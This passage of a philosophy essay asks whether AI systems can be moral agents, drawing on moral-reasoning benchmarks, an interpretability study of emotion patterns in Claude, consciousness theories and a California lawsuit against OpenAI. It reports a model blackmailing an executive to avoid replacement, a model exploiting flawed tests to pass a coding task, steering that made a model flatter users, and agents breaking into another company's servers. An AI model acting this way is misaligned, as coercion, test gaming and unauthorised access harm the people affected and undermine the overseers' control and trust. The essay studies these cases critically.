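The remaining worry is that a machine might know what is right but not be moved to do it. Acquired sociopathy is a better comparison here than psychopathy, since it seems to affect conduct more than judgment. A machine would need something to turn moral judgment into action, as emotion seems to do in people, whether or not the machine felt anything.

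### How well do language models reason about right and wrong?

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how language models reason about moral problems, not just which answers they give. It has 1,000 scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think good reasoning should include or avoid. If a user asks whether to report a colleague who drinks at work, for example, one point might be to mention the danger to other people, and another to suggest something the user could do. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), there are 23,018 of these points, or about 23 per scenario, and the researchers apply them to the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

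Neither a model's scale nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did at moral reasoning, so we can't assume that machines will get better at it just because they get cleverer in other ways. The models also favoured certain moral theories, such as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. The researchers think this may be a side effect of common training methods.

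*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examines whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. It uses Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on general principles. Some models showed "moral decoupling", meaning that the justification they gave systematically failed to match the action they chose. For example, a model might justify its answer on the grounds that a human life matters more than property, yet choose that a man should let his wife die rather than steal the drug that would save her. Moral decoupling also occurred in larger models and with different kinds of prompt.

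The models also gave nearly interchangeable answers to quite different dilemmas. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if a model's scores did not vary from one dilemma to the next, was above 0.90. The study concludes that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that such language normally reflects.

The mismatch between reasons and choices is the most worrying of these findings, because a moral agent has to be guided by its reasons, not just recite them. But people do something similar. Haidt's participants condemned the brother and sister for reasons that the story had ruled out, and nobody concluded that the participants weren't moral agents. The consistency is harder to interpret, because a person who always reasons from principle would also score much the same on every dilemma. Her consistency is a fault only if she misses differences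 between the dilemmas that matter.

The study's explanation is also less well supported than its findings. If training has taught models to imitate moral maturity, we might expect differently trained models to differ, but the type of training had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.065). And a machine doesn't have to go through a child's stages of development to gain the same abilities, just as an adult can learn chess without having played as a child.

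Some of the inconsistency may depend on how people ask the question. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* reports that, in twelve openly available models, prompts based on explicit values and ethical theories made the answers more accurate and more coherent. A person may likewise reason better about a dilemma if a friend asks her who would be harmed and what she has promised.

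All these tests measure function, so a model's score would not show whether it felt anything, and even many conscious people would score poorly. The tests also score what a model writes about a choice, which may differ from what it does when it has a task to finish.

### Changing an emotion pattern changes what a model does

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has studied what moves one of its models to act. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity that correspond to emotions. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "guilty" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and calculated

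pattern for an emotion = average activity for stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions.

They also removed features that were common in emotionally neutral text. The remaining patterns did not depend only on obvious words. When a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern became more active as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although only the number in the message changed.

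The researchers then tested whether the patterns influence the model or merely accompany its answers. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Next, they used a technique called steering to artificially strengthen a pattern while the model processed half of the activities. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over its rival half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" pattern and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

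Steering also affected more serious conduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also raised it, possibly because the model became less hesitant. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

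Steering is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the pattern themselves and observed what happened. It suggests that something in a language model has some of the same function that emotions have in people, by making some actions more likely than others. So Coeckelbergh's choice between a robot with emotions and a robot that only follows rules leaves out at least one kind of machine.

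Machines with more of these patterns wouldn't necessarily behave better. Strengthening the "loving" pattern made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. When a user said their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally suggested coincidence, but with the "loving" pattern strengthened it called the paintings "a profound gift". Strengthening "calm" reduced blackmail but also made the model more likely to give in to users. The patterns resemble human emotions in this way, since a doctor's affection for a patient may also make it harder for her to tell him the truth.

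Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a machine can know what is right and not do it. The model had to write a program that met an impossibly strict time limit, and it could pass the tests only by exploiting a flaw in them. Strengthening "desperate" or weakening "calm" made it do this more often. In one run with "calm" weakened, the model wrote "what if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" and then used the shortcut. It correctly called this cheating, but the word "supposed" suggests it may have thought the task required it, so this isn't a clear case of knowingly doing wrong. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" instead, the model sometimes cheated while writing calm, methodical prose, so its tone doesn't reliably indicate what is driving its behavior.

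None of this shows that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues say that these "functional emotions" do not imply any subjective experience. They also expect models trained on human writing to have similar patterns for hunger and physical discomfort, and nobody would infer from a "hunger" pattern that a model was hungry. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether how a language model processes emotion can teach us anything about biological brains. If it can't, the results also can't show that human emotions would guide choice equally well without being felt.

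### Could a present system feel anything?

To find out whether a machine is conscious, researchers can check whether it has the features that scientific theories of consciousness require. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes several of these theories. Global workspace theories require specialized parts of a system to broadcast information to the rest. Recurrent processing theories require feedback loops, which in vision combine separate features into a single scene.

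Rousse points out that many theories treat unity as essential to conscious experience. When someone eats an apple on a train, the taste, the noise and the view belong to one experience, and that experience flows into the next. Rousse considers it "highly unlikely" that today's language models support unity either at a single moment or over time, citing work by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, Jonathan Birch and David Chalmers.

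This research bears directly on experience, unlike the tests of moral reasoning and the steering experiments. But it depends on computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough to make something conscious, whatever carries them out. Rousse thinks this view is dubious, and if it is false, no program is conscious just because of what it computes. Even if it is true, present models still seem to lack features that leading theories require. Either way, they are probably not conscious, unless the theories have left something out, which is quite possible when researchers agree on so little.

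The work Rousse cites dates from 2023 to 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. But better performance isn't by itself a reason to revise the verdict, because a model can become much better at programming without gaining any feature that these theories connect with experience.

Asking models about their feelings doesn't help much. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop offering it. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, the model said it had no "personal desires or fears" about its existence. Afterwards it said that if it had "something like continuous experience", there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete. The training may have changed only what the model says, and the earlier answer was no more trustworthy because the model had learned it from human writing.

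If Himma is right, present language models are probably not moral agents, however well they reason about moral dilemmas, because they probably lack subjective experience. On Semler's view, that lack would not settle the question, and we would have to look at what the models can do.

### A limited moral agent

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are moral agents but do not rule out a limited kind of artificial moral agent that lacks consciousness. They use four levels from the philosopher James Moor, and illustrate the first three with a toaster:

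| Level | What it takes | The toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its behaviour can help or harm people | It gets hot enough to burn someone's hand |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built it to avoid harm | A light warns people when it is hot |
| Explicit ethical agent | It acts on its own moral deliberation | It turns on the light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people |
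| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | None, since this is the level of a mature human being |

Even a toaster at the third level could do little except make toast and turn on a light. Formosa and colleagues think a machine might count as a limited moral agent if it could deliberate about a wide range of new situations, identify what mattered morally in each, and weigh conflicting principles. They think the most promising design combines learning from examples with general ethical principles that guide its learning. They admit that such a machine might only appear to deliberate, and that anyone who thinks deliberation requires consciousness will reject the idea. They say they are exploring what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness, not arguing that it doesn't.

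They are much more confident about current systems, which they say lack even basic agency. A bacterium has basic agency because it adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems only pursue objectives that others programmed into them, cannot adapt to new contexts, and are "bound to follow the directives set by their programming".

By late 2026 this description looks out of date. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI has since created a framework to identify when its agents act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI would not need this framework if its agents were bound to follow directives. The claim about adapting also looks out of date. In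 the programming experiment, Claude tried one solution, found that it was too slow, tried several others and then exploited the flaw in the tests. A deployed model does not usually keep what it learns from one task to the next unless its developer retrains it, but it does adapt within a task.

Formosa and colleagues could reply that these systems still have no goals of their own, because their goals come from training. But a bacterium didn't choose its goals either. They might add that a bacterium's goal is to keep itself alive, while an AI system has no life to maintain. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter here, since a firefighter who risks her life for a stranger is no less an agent because she isn't looking after herself.

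Formosa and colleagues make a stronger case against full autonomy in AI systems. An autonomous person can examine her values, give some of them up and act on the ones she endorses. Disobeying instructions is not enough, since a dog that slips its lead disobeys too. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under oppression and had their values imposed on them. Children don't choose the values their parents give them either, so the comparison works only if AI systems are much less able than people to question what they have learned.

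Rousse suggests that to be answerable for a claim, a system has to withdraw it *because* someone has shown that it is mistaken, and not merely change its output when it receives new input. Suppose a chatbot says that a train leaves at 9:10, and changes its answer when a user says it leaves at 9:40. If it would have accepted any other time just as readily, it hasn't corrected itself. The steering experiments give some reason to doubt that Claude meets this condition, since strengthening the "happy" pattern made it more likely to abandon a position under pressure, whatever the position's merits. But people also give in more easily in some moods than in others. The results show that reasons don't fully control what Claude says, though reasons may still influence it.

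So the best agents of late 2026 probably have basic agency, although their autonomy is doubtful. They are closer to explicit ethical agents than Formosa and colleagues allowed in 2025, because they can identify moral considerations in many situations. But if their stated reasons often don't guide their choices, they are not yet reliable examples of even the limited kind of moral agent that Formosa and colleagues describe.

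Formosa and colleagues, like Semler, think a moral agent might not be a moral patient. In their view a being must be conscious to be a moral patient, though it need not feel pleasure or pain. A "philosophical Vulcan", who never feels good or bad, can still be aware that someone has frustrated its interests, whereas an unconscious machine can't. People can still affect such a machine, for instance by altering it, even if they can't wrong it. This counts against Floridi and Sanders, who called a moral agent that isn't a moral patient "utterly unrealistic" because they thought nothing could affect such a being.

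### Should it matter who decides?

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, considers whether we should mind which moral decisions we leave to an artificial moral agent that feels nothing. Semler rejects Indifference, the view that we have no reason to prefer a human decision-maker to an equally competent machine. The argument for Indifference is that we seem to have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, so preferring a doctor to an equally competent machine may be mere prejudice in favour of our own species.

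Semler's objection is that some decisions call for more than moral agency, not that people make better moral decisions. Unlike a person, an unfeeling machine would not be a moral patient and would have at most a functional equivalent of emotions. She thinks these differences matter when a decision involves relationships or certain forms of responsibility.

A machine deciding whether an unconscious man should have another operation might weigh the same facts the same way as his daughter and reach the same decision. He might still have wanted her to decide, because she loves him and will have to live with the result. The shopkeeper at the parole hearing might similarly want a decision from someone who could be sorry for getting it wrong. Neither reason applies to deciding which of two bridges to repair first, where a good decision may be enough.

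If felt emotion matters this much, it should also matter when we choose between people. A parole official who felt nothing for the prisoner or the shopkeeper would be a worse choice than a sympathetic one, even if both made equally good decisions. Some people will accept this, but we don't usually test judges for sympathy, and a rule excluding people who felt too little could easily be unfair to autistic people or people with alexithymia, whom others often wrongly see as cold. It would be safer to rely on the other difference, which is that any human official is a moral patient with a life of their own, and so has something at stake when others hold them responsible.

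### Who is responsible for what a machine does?

In 2020 Behdadi and Munthe proposed that philosophers ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, instead of arguing about which conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent. They found the debate about those conditions "conceptually confused and practically inert", because its participants often mean different things by moral agency and because settling it would not help anyone decide what to do with actual machines.

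We can answer that question differently for different ways of holding someone responsible. After a harmful decision, we may ask whoever made it to explain it, repair the damage, pay compensation and show remorse. An AI system might be able to give a useful explanation and help with the repair, but it has no money of its own, so somebody else will have to pay. If it feels nothing, any remorse it expresses will be insincere. We could therefore require explanations from a machine without treating it as deserving punishment.

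Consciousness still matters under this proposal. If a system could suffer, punishing it would hurt it, and we would have to decide whether it deserved that. Behdadi and Munthe are right that we needn't settle what moral agency is before we regulate machines, but we will have to return to that question to answer some of the practical ones.

A California court may soon have to decide who is responsible for what OpenAI's agents did. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Boone, the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It calls the company a "public nuisance", the legal term for something that harms or endangers the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from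 the risky ones.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices. According to the suit, company officials told Bonta's office that they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and OpenAI then obstructed his investigation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

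*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Johnson would agree, since she thinks the designer of a program that learns to break into computers still acts through it. But the suit is about what OpenAI knew and what precautions it took, so it doesn't depend on Johnson's view that machines can never be moral agents, or on Himma's view that they would have to be conscious. Even if OpenAI's AI agents were moral agents, the company could still be at fault for not supervising them adequately, just as a hospital that ignores complaints about a dangerous surgeon is at fault along with the surgeon.

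The alleged 80 incidents would make it harder for OpenAI to say that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI replies that every major AI company has identified the same problem. That may help to show that the suit unfairly singles it out, but it also suggests that the danger was well known. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". That is a reason to make the company pay whether or not its agents have minds.

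The case would be harder if a developer had taken every reasonable precaution and its agents had still done something nobody could have predicted. A law could make the developer compensate the victims anyway, as some laws already do with people who keep dangerous animals. But if the developer had done nothing wrong and the agents were not moral agents, the victims would have nobody to blame.
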